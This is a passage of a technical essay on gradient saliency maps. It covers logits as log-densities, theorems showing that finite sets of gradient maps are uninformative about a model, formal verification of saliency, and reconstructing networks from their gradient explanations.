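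However, some trained networks have a shift that varies with the image. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's logits. They added the same small number, at most 0.3, to all the logits. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs, this mainly altered the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. When they brightened the original photographs instead, the shift in that classifier's logits grew with the brightness. The relationship was much weaker in an ordinary classifier. They note that the training loss does not encourage this behavior. Part of a logit map may therefore show what would make the picture brighter or sharper, which has no bearing on the class.

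### Logits as log-densities

Logit maps often highlight the object in the picture, even though they could look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits contain a rough model of what images of each class look like.

A probability density over images gives each possible image a number that is higher for more typical images, with a total of one over all of them. Any classifier's logits define such a density for images and classes together:

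p(x, c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the total equal to one, and it is finite because pixel values have a limited range. Computing the class probabilities for a given image from this density gives the softmax formula. The logit is then the logarithm of a density plus the constant log Z. Nobody can compute log Z in practice, but taking the gradient removes it. So if the classes are equally common, the logit map for "dog" is the gradient of log p(x | dog), and it shows which changes to the pixels would make the image a more typical dog according to the network.

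Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, use the same density to split the logit gradient in two:

∇S_c = ∇log p(c | x) + ∇log p(x)

The first term concerns the choice of class, while the second is the same for every class and concerns how typical the image is overall. At (3, 1), the dog gradient of (2, −1) splits into (0.095, −0.095) and (1.905, −0.905), so nearly all of the map comes from the second term, which is unrelated to telling dogs from cats. A shared shift g changes only the second term.

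The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so ordinary training doesn't require the density to be realistic. It can at best teach a network the ratios between the densities of different classes. Adding a class of artificial noise with a known density, which ordinary image classifiers lack, can overcome this limit. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) shows that if the noise is spread evenly, an ideal classifier's dog logit minus its noise logit equals log p(x | dog) plus a constant.

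### The score-matching experiment

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that logit maps become more orderly and more useful as the network's implicit density gets closer to the real one. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, trying to make the density more accurate in one version and less accurate in another.

To improve it they used score matching, where "score" means the gradient of a log-density. The aim is to make the model's gradient equal to that of the true density, which nobody knows. Fortunately, integration by parts turns the average squared distance between the two into a constant plus the average of

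tr(∇²S) + ½·‖∇S‖²,

which involves only the model. Here tr(∇²S) is the sum of the second derivatives of the logit, one for each coordinate. It is negative where the logit has a peak, so minimising the whole expression puts each training image near a gentle peak.

Computing the second derivatives is slow, so they estimated their sum from the average change in the logit when they added a little random noise to the image. They also had to penalise very large values, because otherwise the network could put an infinitely sharp spike on every training image. They replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation, since the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere.

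For comparison, they trained one network to make the sum of second derivatives large, which they call anti-score-matching, and another with only a penalty on gradient size. To judge the densities, they started from random images, changed the pixels to raise a class's logit, and checked how often a separate classifier assigned the result to that class.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
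|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

They then tested the maps by replacing the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour and measuring the network's accuracy. They used accuracy rather than the change in a logit because that change partly reflects how typical the altered image is. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty kept their accuracy best, and the anti-score-matched network did worst. The maps of the first two also looked clearer, and the same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10.

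A network that is less sensitive to its inputs would do well in this test even with poor maps. To rule this out, Srinivas and Fleuret used the maps of all four networks to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. The maps of the networks trained with score matching and the gradient penalty again did best, and beat the ordinary network's own maps. This removes the effect of robustness, but the result is strange if a map is supposed to explain the network it came from, because another network's gradients can't contain more information about the ordinary network than its own gradients do. Maps probably do well in this test when they highlight the object in the picture, which is useful to any classifier.

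The results fit the hypothesis, but I think they fit a simpler one about as well. The gradient penalty has no term for matching a density, yet it produced the most recognisable images in the main comparison. Since score matching also penalises large gradients, smoothness may account for much of the improvement in both networks. Score matching was also unreliable. In seven of the 20 combinations of settings that Srinivas and Fleuret tried, the generated images were less recognisable than the ordinary network's, although in two of the seven the classifier itself had trained badly.

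The experiment gives even less support to the idea that density explains the maps of *ordinary* networks. The ordinary network assigned a higher density to noisy copies of photographs than to the photographs themselves, so its density is a poor model of what photographs look like. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would align the two densities, though they suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, may itself favour small gradients.

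They advise avoiding logit maps or, failing that, using them only with networks trained by score matching or with a gradient penalty. Someone who can't retrain the network can instead take the gradient of a log-probability or a logit difference, which needs about as much compute and removes the shift shared by all the logits.

### Later tests of the density hypothesis

The most direct later test compares a classifier's gradients with a separate estimate of the gradient of the log-density. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, calculated this estimate from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They compared it with the gradients of classifiers trained to various degrees of robustness, using a standard measure of how similar two pictures look to people.

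On CIFAR-10, the gradients of ordinary classifiers did not look much like those of the density. The similarity rose as training made the classifiers more robust, then fell when they became so insensitive that their accuracy dropped. This happened with all three kinds of robust training tested, including a gradient penalty. So the link between orderly maps and density holds for moderately robust networks, but there is little sign of it in ordinary ones.

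Srinivas and colleagues also changed the explanation, arguing that orderly gradients follow the parts of the image that distinguish the classes and not the full distribution of images. An ideal classifier's output doesn't depend on a background that is unrelated to the class, so its probability gradients should be zero there, whereas the density of images depends on the background too. In the formula from Yang and colleagues, the new claim is about ∇log p(c | x), while the original hypothesis was about ∇log p(c | x) + ∇log p(x). Their measurements don't distinguish the two hypotheses very well, because they had no ideal classifier to compare with and used the density gradient as a substitute.

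*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) connects the original hypothesis to a weaker one, that good maps point along the thin surface on which natural images lie. If images are spread evenly around this surface, a realistic density implies gradients that point along it. The reverse doesn't follow, so finding such gradients in a network would not confirm that its logits are log-densities.

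Ordinary classifiers retain much information about what images look like. In *Discriminative Score Function*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) produced images with recognisable structure from random noise, using an off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier and no class labels. But their method compares the network's weights with the gradient of a different loss with respect to those weights. It never treats a logit as a log-density, so its success doesn't show whether a logit map is the gradient of a log-density.

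## What one map, or any finite number of maps, can rule out

Most of the results so far assume that we have a saliency map at every input, but a real user has perhaps a few hundred, and often only one. We have already seen that adding a ReLU that stays off at all the mapped inputs can change the model elsewhere without changing any of those maps. Günther and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for several broad classes of model, no finite set of gradient maps narrows down the outputs at other inputs any further than the model's outputs at the mapped inputs already do.

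### What makes a map informative

Suppose we know the output of a model f at an input x₀, and we know that f belongs to a certain function class. In the revision of their paper dated 30 November 2026, Günther and colleagues compare two sets of functions from that class:

- the prediction-matching functions, which have the same output as f at x₀
- the map-matching functions, which have the same output and the same map as f at x₀.

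The map is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one prediction-matching function. We may still learn nothing useful from a non-trivial map. For example, the blank map of a decision tree is non-trivial because it rules out trees that split exactly at x₀, which have no gradient there. But shifting such a split very slightly gives a tree with a blank map and almost the same behaviour.

The definition of *informative* deals with this by comparing outputs. Suppose we draw n test inputs at random, so that each function gives a list of n outputs. The map is informative for that n if, with positive probability, some prediction-matching function gives a list that no map-matching function can give. The tree's blank map fails this test because, if a tree splits exactly at x₀, we can move the split into the gap between x₀ and the nearest test input without changing any output on the list.

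Whether a map is informative can depend on n, the number of test inputs. Suppose we know that a model has the form ax² + bx + c and that its output at 0 is 0, and the map tells us that its slope at 0 is 1. The model must then be x + ax², for some unknown a. Its output at either 1 or 2 could still be anything, so the map is uninformative for n = 1. But the output at 2 must be four times the output at 1, minus 2. Without the map, any pair of outputs would be possible, so the map is informative for n = 2.

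Günther and colleagues call an explanation method *fully uninformative* for a function class if, for every model in the class and almost every x₀, the explanation is uninformative for every n. They call it *informative* for the class if, for every model in the class and almost every x₀, the explanation is informative once n is large enough.

Their original version, from August 2025, used a different measure, the Rademacher complexity of the two sets, which is how well the functions in a set can match random labels of −1 and 1. This measure can miss information that an explanation provides. Suppose the model could be any function with outputs between −1 and 1, and an explanation reveals that it only ever outputs exactly −1 or exactly 1. That rules out nearly every list of outputs, but the remaining functions can still match any labels perfectly, so the complexity stays the same. An explanation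 that is uninformative under the new definition is also uninformative under the old one, so the change strengthens the negative results. The positive results hold under both definitions.

A saliency map can be informative without determining the model. Günther and colleagues prove that, for linear models with bounded coefficients, even the size and position of the largest gradient entry are informative. Yet 3·x1 + 2·x2 and 3·x1 − 2·x2 are different models with the same largest entry, 3, in the same position, x1.

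### The gradient theorems

One gradient map and one output determine a linear model, so the map is informative there. Günther and colleagues then widen the class to include every differentiable function within some small distance ε of a linear one. Gradient maps are fully uninformative for this wider class, however small ε is. For example, x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope at 0 is 11. Changing the plus sign to a minus makes the slope −9. For models like these, two outputs are far more useful than a gradient. If ε is 0.001, the outputs at 0 and 1 give the slope of the underlying line to within 0.002.

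The table shows this result and their main theorem about gradients. The inputs come from a bounded region, and no part of the region has zero probability.

| What the user knows about the model | Is a gradient map informative? |
|---|---|
| Linear, with bounded coefficients | Yes |
| Differentiable, and within ε of such a linear function | No |
| Differentiable | No |
| Continuously differentiable, with gradients shorter than α | No |
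| A polynomial of any degree | No |
| Gradients have bounded length and change by at most β per unit of distance | Yes |
| A polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients | Yes |

β is a curvature bound, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the input moves, and a limit on the gradient's length cannot replace it.

The negative results hold even for polynomials, which are infinitely differentiable. For any finite set of test inputs and any choice of outputs, some polynomial takes those outputs at those inputs and also has the required output and gradient at x₀. Its degree may be enormous, and it may swing wildly between the test inputs. Bounding both the degree and the coefficients prevents this, because it also bounds the second derivatives, and therefore the curvature, throughout the region.

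### How to hide a wrong slope

The proof of the negative results changes a model near x₀ and nowhere else. We can do this explicitly for a model with one input. Start with f(x) = x, whose slope is 1 everywhere, and for |x| below r add

−6x(1 − x²/r²)².

At 0 the added term is 0 and has a slope of −6, so the output is still 0 but its slope falls from 1 to −5. The term is largest in size at x = ±r/√5, where it changes the output by about 1.72r. At x = ±r the term and its slope both reach zero, so the new model joins the old one smoothly, and the output is unchanged beyond ±r.

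With r = 0.001, the new model's output differs from x by less than 0.002, and only for inputs between −0.001 and 0.001. Someone who saw its saliency map at 0 would conclude that raising x lowers the output and be wrong about almost every other input.

Now suppose the map shows a slope of −5. Does this exclude the outputs that f(x) = x gives on some test inputs? A randomly drawn test input almost never equals 0 exactly, so we can choose r smaller than the distance from 0 to the nearest one. The changed model then has the slope on the map and the same outputs as f(x) = x on every test input, so the map doesn't exclude those outputs. This argument depends on choosing r after seeing the test inputs. By the definition of a derivative, any map describes the model well close enough to the input where it was computed, but the user doesn't know how close that is.

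A limit of 6 on the size of the slope allows this change at any scale, because the changed model's slope stays between −5 and 5.8 whatever r is. But its curvature reaches 48/r at the edges of the changed stretch, so a curvature limit of 10 rules out this change for every r below 4.8. A change with a better shape could be narrower, but its slope would still have to climb from −5, overshoot 1 to make up the lost height, and come back down to 1. With a curvature limit of 10, this is impossible for r below about 1.45.

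With more inputs and a limit α on the gradient's length, the proof that Günther and colleagues give starts from any prediction-matching model g and adds

(1/k) · sin(k · v·(x − x₀)) · φ(x).

Here v is the gradient on the map minus the gradient of g at x₀, and φ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at x₀ and fades to 0 before it reaches any test input. A large k makes the change in output tiny without affecting the new gradient at x₀. However, the proof has a gap, because a sine falls as steeply as it rises. If α is 1, g has slope 0.9, and the map shows −0.9, then the new slope reaches about 2.7 close to x₀, which exceeds the limit. Replacing the sine with tanh, whose slope is always between 0 and 1, fixes the proof, so the theorem is correct.

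ReLU networks are not differentiable at their creases, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly, but a piecewise linear version of the same trick works. Adding

3·max(0, x + r) − 9·max(0, x + r/3) + 9·max(0, x − r/3) − 3·max(0, x − r)

to f(x) = x again makes the slope −5 at 0 and changes nothing beyond r. It takes four extra ReLUs. The same is possible with more inputs, though it takes more ReLUs, so a gradient map is also fully uninformative if all we know is that the model is a ReLU network of some unknown size. It is a different matter if the user knows where the creases are. Günther and colleagues prove that the map is then informative, since together with the output it determines the linear formula that applies around x₀.

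### Any finite number of maps

Günther and colleagues prove that if one gradient map is fully uninformative for any of the unrestricted classes in their main theorem, so is any finite number of maps. People often collect many local explanations, for instance to average them, in the hope of understanding the whole model, but doing this with gradient maps doesn't solve the problem. In this result, the prediction-matching functions must have the right outputs at all the mapped inputs, and the map-matching functions must also have the right maps there. The proof makes a separate change around each mapped input, small enough that the changes don't overlap or reach a test input.

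For example, we can change f(x) = x around each of 1,000 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, with r equal to one millionth. All 1,000 maps then show a slope of −5, and so does their average. Yet the model still rises from about 0 to about 1 and equals x exactly on 99.8% of the interval.

If the slope never exceeds 6 in absolute value, the user in this example can determine every other output to within about 0.003 from the 1,000 outputs alone, because every input is within 0.0005 of a mapped one. The theorem shows only that the maps add no information beyond what those outputs provide.

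This is consistent with the theorem that gradients at every input determine a model up to a constant. If a model's slope of −5 at 0 does not reflect its behavior more widely, the model must have other slopes nearby, and maps at every input would include them. A finite collection of maps always leaves gaps between inputs where the slope can change undetected.

A curvature bound connects the two results. Suppose a one-input model has maps a distance h apart, and we estimate the slope at every input from the nearest map. Each estimate is wrong by at most βh/2, and if we add up the slopes over one unit of distance, the estimated change in output is wrong by at most βh/4. With β = 10, this is 0.025 for maps 0.01 apart and 0.0025 for maps 0.001 apart. The error approaches zero as the gaps shrink, but without a curvature bound it need not shrink at all. Adding up the 1,000 slopes above gives a fall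 of 5, but the model's output rises by 1, and the error could be just as large with a million maps.

### What a curvature bound lets us predict

If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, then at a distance t from x₀ it differs from the gradient on the map by at most βt. Integrating this along the straight line from x₀ to x gives the Taylor bound:

|f(x) − f(x₀) − ∇f(x₀)·(x − x₀)| ≤ (β/2)·‖x − x₀‖².

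If we use the map's gradient to extrapolate the output in a straight line, the error is at most half the curvature bound times the squared distance from the input. The table applies this to a one-input model whose output at 0 is 0 and whose slope there is 1. The user also knows that the slope never exceeds 6 in size and the curvature never exceeds 10.

| Input | Possible outputs without the map | Possible outputs with the map |
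|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.2 | −1.2 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −3 to 3 | −0.75 to 1.75 |

Beyond 0.2, the user can no longer be sure that the output is higher than at 0. In general, this limit along the direction of the gradient is twice the gradient's length divided by β.

The positive half of the main theorem follows from the same bound. Günther and colleagues flip a map-matching model about its output at x₀, which keeps the prediction at x₀ but reverses the gradient there. Close to x₀, in roughly the direction of the gradient, every map-matching model must output more than f(x₀), while the flipped model outputs less. Random test inputs have some chance of landing in this region, where the map rules out the flipped model's outputs. If the gradient at x₀ is zero, a similar argument compares the map-matching models with one whose gradient there is nonzero.

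Whoever makes the map can supply the curvature bound that the user needs. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as one that comes with a radius r, a number δ, and a guarantee that within r of x₀ the map changes by at most δ per unit of distance. Gradient maps with this guarantee are informative even if we otherwise know only that the gradients are continuous and bounded.

This would be easy to do for the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + x2. At (3, 1) the output is 5, the gradient is (2, −1), and the nearest crease is √2 away. The gradient is constant within that distance, so δ is 0 and the user can calculate every output there exactly. At (3.5, 0.5), for instance, the output must be 6.5.

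Some guarantees about a map's stability do not limit how far the network's output can move. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) gives one such guarantee, which covers the order of the scores in a map averaged over noisy copies of the image. If the image moves by up to a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, for example, a pixel with a score of 0.8 is certain to stay ahead of any pixel with a score of 0.63 or less. This guarantee is useful to a reader who wants to know which pixels rank highest.

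Some other kinds of explanation are informative without any such bound, because they describe a whole region rather than a single point. If we know the closest input that the classifier labels differently from x₀, we know that every closer input has the same label as x₀. Günther and colleagues prove that this kind of explanation is informative even for arbitrary continuous functions. In practice, though, software searches for a nearby input with a different label and can't guarantee that it is the nearest. Without that guarantee, the explanation is again uninformative for these functions.

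### How many maps it would take

With a curvature bound, we could in principle compute maps at enough inputs to predict the model's output everywhere. Suppose every input coordinate lies between 0 and 1, β is 10, and we want to predict every output to within 0.1. By the Taylor bound, each map is accurate enough up to a distance of about 0.14 from the input where we computed it.

A better way of combining the maps could not extend this very far. Suppose the model is linear and some input has no map within a distance R. Adding or subtracting a smooth hill centred on that input, with radius R, height βR²/4 and curvature no greater than β, changes no map and no output at any mapped input. Once R exceeds 0.2, the hill is more than 0.1 high, and nobody could tell from the maps whether it is there. Balls of radius 0.2 around the mapped inputs must therefore cover the whole cube, so the number of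 maps must be at least the volume of the cube divided by the volume of one ball.

| Number of input coordinates | Minimum number of maps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 3.8 million |
| 20 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁰⁹ |

For a grey image with 10,000 pixels, the minimum has more than 20,000 digits.

Requiring the model to be even smoother does not remove the exponential growth in the number of samples needed. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) cites a theorem by Novak and Woźniakowski about infinitely differentiable functions of d inputs whose derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size. Approximating all of these functions with an error below 1 everywhere takes at least 2^(d/2) samples if d is even.

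The same reasoning applies to saliency maps. Suppose we group the inputs into pairs and consider functions that are linear in each of the sums x1 + x2, x3 + x4 and so on, with products of different sums allowed. Such a function has 2^(d/2) free coefficients. Requiring an output or a gradient entry to be zero at some input gives one linear equation in those coefficients. If there are fewer equations than coefficients, some function that is not zero everywhere has zero output and a blank map at every mapped input. We can scale it so that its largest absolute value is 1. The function and its negative then have identical maps and outputs at every mapped input, but somewhere one of them gives 1 and the other −1. With 100 inputs there are about 10¹⁵ coefficients, and each map and its output give only 101 equations, so we would need at least 10¹³ maps to rule out such a pair.

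These counts are for the whole cube. A user who cares only about realistic images needs maps only near those images, so the relevant dimension is the number of ways realistic images can vary. That dimension could be far smaller than the number of pixels, but the number of maps needed still grows exponentially with it. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) concludes that smoothness assumptions usually do not make such high-dimensional problems manageable, and that assumptions about a function's structure are often better suited. For saliency maps, making such assumptions means knowing something about how the network is built.

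### How much weight the theorems bear

Günther and colleagues present their framework as one for tabular data and leave text and language models to future work. I think this is too cautious for gradients, because their proofs treat an input as a list of numbers, and an image is also a list of numbers. The negative results require little more than that a random test input almost never coincides with one whose map we have. The positive results are more fragile, since a map's largest entries may describe only how the network behaves away from realistic images.

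A more serious limitation is that the framework treats a function as ruled out only if it contradicts a map, however contrived the function is. The changed model with 1,000 wrong slopes is possible, but someone or something would have to put the changes exactly at the inputs where the maps were computed.

Suppose instead that the model, which has one input, is fixed before we make maps at 1,000 inputs chosen at random between 0 and 1. If every map shows a slope of 1, we can be 95% confident that the slope is 1 on at least 99.7% of the interval. If we also know that the slope never exceeds 6 in size, we can be equally confident that the output rises by between 0.979 and 1.015 across the interval. The same reasoning works along the line between any two inputs of a larger model, without the number of maps growing exponentially. Yet gradient maps are fully uninformative for this class of models.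 Günther and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave high-probability arguments to future research.

This argument depends on the random choice, so it can't be used by someone who makes maps only for interesting photographs, or by a loan applicant who receives a single map from the bank. The theorems are most relevant to people like the applicant, who want to know what would happen if they changed something but can't run the model. Even an exact gradient, supplied in good faith, is uninformative if the applicant knows nothing about how fast the gradient can change.

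Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, and the definition is very lenient. Any narrowing counts if it has a positive probability, even if a random test input would practically never fall close enough to x₀ for the narrowing to be useful. The definition also doesn't specify what the information is or how a person could extract it. Günther and colleagues don't conclude that uninformative explanations are worthless. A developer looking for bugs can use a gradient map as a hint and check the hint by running the model.

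### Proving that a map implies a prediction

Someone who has the network's weights doesn't need to consider rival functions and can ask whether this one network gives the same label to every input with a certain plain gradient map. Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025) call this property saliency-robustness in *Towards Robust Saliency Maps* and propose using formal verification to prove or disprove it.

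We can do this by hand for the small classifier whose dog logit is the running example and whose cat logit is x2 + 1. This classifier predicts "dog" when x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.5.

- Does a dog-logit map of (0, 1) imply "cat"? Yes. This map occurs only where x1 is less than x2, and the classifier always predicts "cat" there.
- Does a dog-logit map of (2, −1) imply "dog"? No. The input (0.1, 0) has this map, but its dog logit is 0.2 and its cat logit is 1.

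Real networks have far too many regions to check by hand. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Le et al., 2025) combines two existing programs for verifying neural networks, Marabou and Crown. Marabou either proves that the property being checked holds, finds an input that violates it, or stops without a conclusion, for example because it ran out of time. On ReLU networks with a single layer of 10 neurons, Marabou always reached a conclusion.

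Le and colleagues tested the approach on a synthetic dataset and on the MNIST handwritten digits, and found plain gradients surprisingly effective as certificates of the predicted class. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a map that looks sensible, because it covers every input with the specified map, including untested ones. But these are simple tasks, and each proof applies to only one network.

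A certificate based on the gradient of a logit may also depend on something unrelated to the decision. Adding max(0, x1 − x2 − 0.5) to both logits of the small classifier changes no probability, and therefore no decision, but the dog-logit map becomes (3, −2) wherever the classifier predicts "dog", and (2, −1) or (0, 1) wherever it predicts "cat". Each of these maps now determines the label.

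## Kinds of model that a few gradients do determine

We can learn little from a finite set of maps about a ReLU network of unknown size, or about an arbitrary smooth function, because such a model can have a bump away from all the inputs where we computed the maps. Narrower classes of model leave less room for such bumps. One map and one output determine a linear model w·x + b, but maps alone never determine b.

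### A saliency map is one number short

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, turned this missing number into a general limit on saliency maps. A linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, but a saliency map has only D scores. They considered two properties that a map of a piecewise linear model might have:

- Weak dependence: within each linear piece, the map depends only on the weights and constant of that piece, so it is the same at every input there.
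- Completeness: anyone who knows the map and the input can calculate the output. This is looser than requiring the scores to add up to the change from a baseline, because any formula is allowed.

They proved that no saliency map is both weakly dependent and complete. Within a piece, a weakly dependent map turns the D + 1 numbers in w and b into D numbers, so two different formulas, w·x + b and w′·x + b′, must share a map. If the map were also complete, the two formulas would give the same output at every input in the piece, which is impossible because linear formulas that agree throughout an open region are identical.

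The counting step has a gap, because one number can store two if we interleave their digits. For example, a weight of 0.37 and a constant of 0.52 could become the single score 0.3572. The theorem still holds for maps that change continuously with the model's parameters, as the gradient within a piece does.

In a second version of the theorem, the reader also has a map made at a baseline and needs to find only the change in output between the two inputs. The two maps still don't determine that change, as the running example f(x1, x2) = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + x2 and its biased variant g(x1, x2) = 2·max(0, x1 − x2 − 1) + x2 show. Both have the gradient (0, 1) at (1, 3) and (2, −1) at (3, 1), but between those inputs f rises from 3 to 5 while g stays at 3.

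Integrated gradients is complete when the reader knows the output at the baseline, so it can't have weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, the map is (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). It ranks x2 higher at the first point and x1 higher at the second, although the same formula applies at both. They call this counter-intuitive, and it is for someone who wants to know how the model behaves near the input. But a map that accounts for the whole change in output from the baseline should depend on how much of the path lies in each piece.

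Their remedy is to report the biases too. We can treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so its output equals its gradient times its input, added up over all the inputs:

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

Here b lists the biases and ∇_b f is the gradient with respect to them. Srinivas and Fleuret call the two sets of terms together the full gradient. For g at (3, 1), the input gradient contributes 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The hidden unit's bias is −1 and the gradient with respect to that bias is 2, so the bias contributes −2. The total is 3, which is the correct output. For f, which has no biases, the total is 5.

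The full gradient is both complete and weakly dependent, but a reader who has the gradient and the output can find the total of the bias terms by subtraction, so the full gradient adds nothing to those two for predicting the model within one region. It does show how the total divides among the units, with units that are off contributing zero. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad rescales these terms and merges them into a single saliency map, so the impossibility theorem applies again.

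### What a jump in the gradient reveals

One map and one output give the linear formula for a whole region of a ReLU network, but they don't show where the region ends or what happens beyond it. We need maps from both sides of a border to learn that.

In the running example, the gradient changes from (0, 1) at (1, 3) to (2, −1) at (3, 1), a jump of (2, −2). Only the hidden unit max(0, x1 − x2) switches on between these inputs, and the rest of the network contributes the same gradient at both. The jump is therefore the unit's input weights, (1, −1), multiplied by its output weight, 2.

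The jump doesn't show on which side of the border the unit is active. We can also write f as 2·max(0, x2 − x1) + 2·x1 − x2, where the unit is active on the other side and a different linear term compensates. Both versions compute the same function, so they have the same jump.

### Reconstructing a network from chosen inputs

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, used these jumps to recover an entire network. Their setting is a company that keeps its model secret but returns an output and a gradient for any input a customer sends. The network has one hidden layer of h ReLUs and no biases:

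f(x) = Σ wᵢ·max(0, Aᵢ·x)

The important assumption is that the weight vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, so there can be no more hidden units than inputs. Milli and colleagues also assume that each has length 1 and that no two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

Without biases, every border passes through the origin, and a random line crosses each border exactly once. The algorithm takes a long segment of such a line, compares the gradients at its ends and midpoint, and keeps a half in which the gradient changes. It repeats this until the segment is so short that it almost certainly contains only one border. Subtracting the gradients at the two ends then gives wᵢAᵢ or its negative. The algorithm continues along the line until it has found all h units.

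We can work through this by hand if we replace the last term of f with max(0, x2), which leaves f unchanged where x2 is positive. The points (1, 3), (3, 1) and (5, −1) lie on a line, and the gradients there are (0, 1), (2, −1) and (2, −2). The gradient jumps by (2, −2) between the first two points and by (0, −1) between the last two, and each jump comes from one hidden unit.

Milli and colleagues find the side of its boundary on which each unit is active by solving a set of linear equations using 2h outputs. Gradients would also be enough, because every gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active units, and the jumps are linearly independent, so only one combination of them gives that sum. In the example, the gradient at (3, 1) is (2, −1), which is the first jump minus the second, so both units are active there and the second has weights (0, 1).

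The algorithm succeeds with probability 1 − δ using O(h·log(h/δ)) queries. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, because more inputs add weights but also make each gradient return more numbers. For example, a network with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has about a million weights, and each query returns 10,001 numbers, so at least about 100 queries are necessary. The algorithm needs only a logarithmic factor more. With outputs alone, at least about a million queries are necessary. Milli and colleagues also give a version that uses only outputs. It estimates each gradient from small steps along every coordinate, which is exact within a region but multiplies the number of queries by roughly the number of inputs.

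This is compatible with the theorem that finitely many gradient maps are uninformative for ReLU networks of unknown size. A bump that is zero outside a small area needs several units whose weights cancel outside that area, which linearly independent weights can't do.

### How well copying works in practice

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained one copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original, and another to match the outputs alone. They measured the accuracy of each copy on 10,000 test images. The table gives the approximate number of queries needed.

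| Original network | With gradients | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, MNIST digits | 1 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional, MNIST digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

Theory predicts the result in the first row. If a one-layer classifier gives the probability p = σ(w·x), where σ is the sigmoid function, its gradient is p(1 − p)·w, so one gradient and one output are enough to compute w. For the deeper networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 only about tenfold.

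Using gradients reduces the number of queries more than it reduces the amount of information collected. Ten gradients of a single class score on MNIST contain 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 lists of ten probabilities contain 10,000. Accuracy on test images is also a much weaker standard than computing the same function, because two classifiers can both label 95% of digits correctly and still disagree about almost everything that isn't a digit.

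Milli and colleagues made the task harder in several ways:

- Smoothed maps: copies trained on SmoothGrad maps did practically as well as copies trained on plain gradients.
- No real images: with random noise as the queries, 10 gradient queries gave a copy of the MNIST convolutional network with 84% accuracy, and 10,000 output queries gave 71%. For the CIFAR-10 convolutional network the figures were 50% and 11%, where guessing would score 10%.
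- Unknown architecture: gradients reduced the queries a hundredfold when a two-layer network copied a one-layer one, but at first only tenfold the other way round. They hardly helped when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11.

### Maps at random inputs

Searching along a line for borders requires choosing the inputs. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) shows that exact gradients at random inputs can still identify a network with one hidden layer, no biases and linearly independent weights. A network with m hidden units has 2ᵐ regions, one for each combination of units that are on, and the gradient in each region is the sum of the vectors wᵢAᵢ for those units. The method collects at least one gradient from every region and keeps the gradients that are not sums of other gradients.

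The number of random maps needed grows quickly with the number of units. If all regions are equally likely, then by their argument, finding every region with 95% probability takes about 10,000 maps for a 10-unit network and about 18 million for a 20-unit network.

Far fewer maps are enough to determine the network, though. Suppose each of the 20 units is on for a random half of the inputs, independently of the others. After about 20 maps, there are roughly a million possible on-off patterns for any one unit of a rival network. Each further map rules out any given wrong pattern with probability at least 1/4. About 100 maps then have a 95% chance of excluding every rival of the same size. Finding the network from those maps could still take a computer a long time.

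Pukdee and colleagues mainly study the reverse problem. They train a new model to have gradients similar to ones taken to be right, which come from an expert or another model, so that it needs fewer labelled examples. Their general bound on the trained model's error is the sum of three terms: the lowest error of any model that satisfies the gradient constraint with a small margin, the complexity of the set of models that roughly satisfy it, and a term that shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. A good constraint reduces the complexity term, while a wrong one raises the first term by excluding the accurate models.

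Their measure of complexity is again Rademacher complexity, the ability to fit random labels. For linear models with weights no longer than B, and n inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the usual bound on this is B/√n. Requiring the gradient to lie within an angle τ of a given direction multiplies the bound by

p·sin τ + (1 − p)/2, where p = erf(√d·sin τ/√2).

The function erf comes from the normal distribution. With 1,000 inputs to the model and an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the factor is about 0.1. Since the bound is proportional to 1/√n, a hundredth as many labels would then give the same value.

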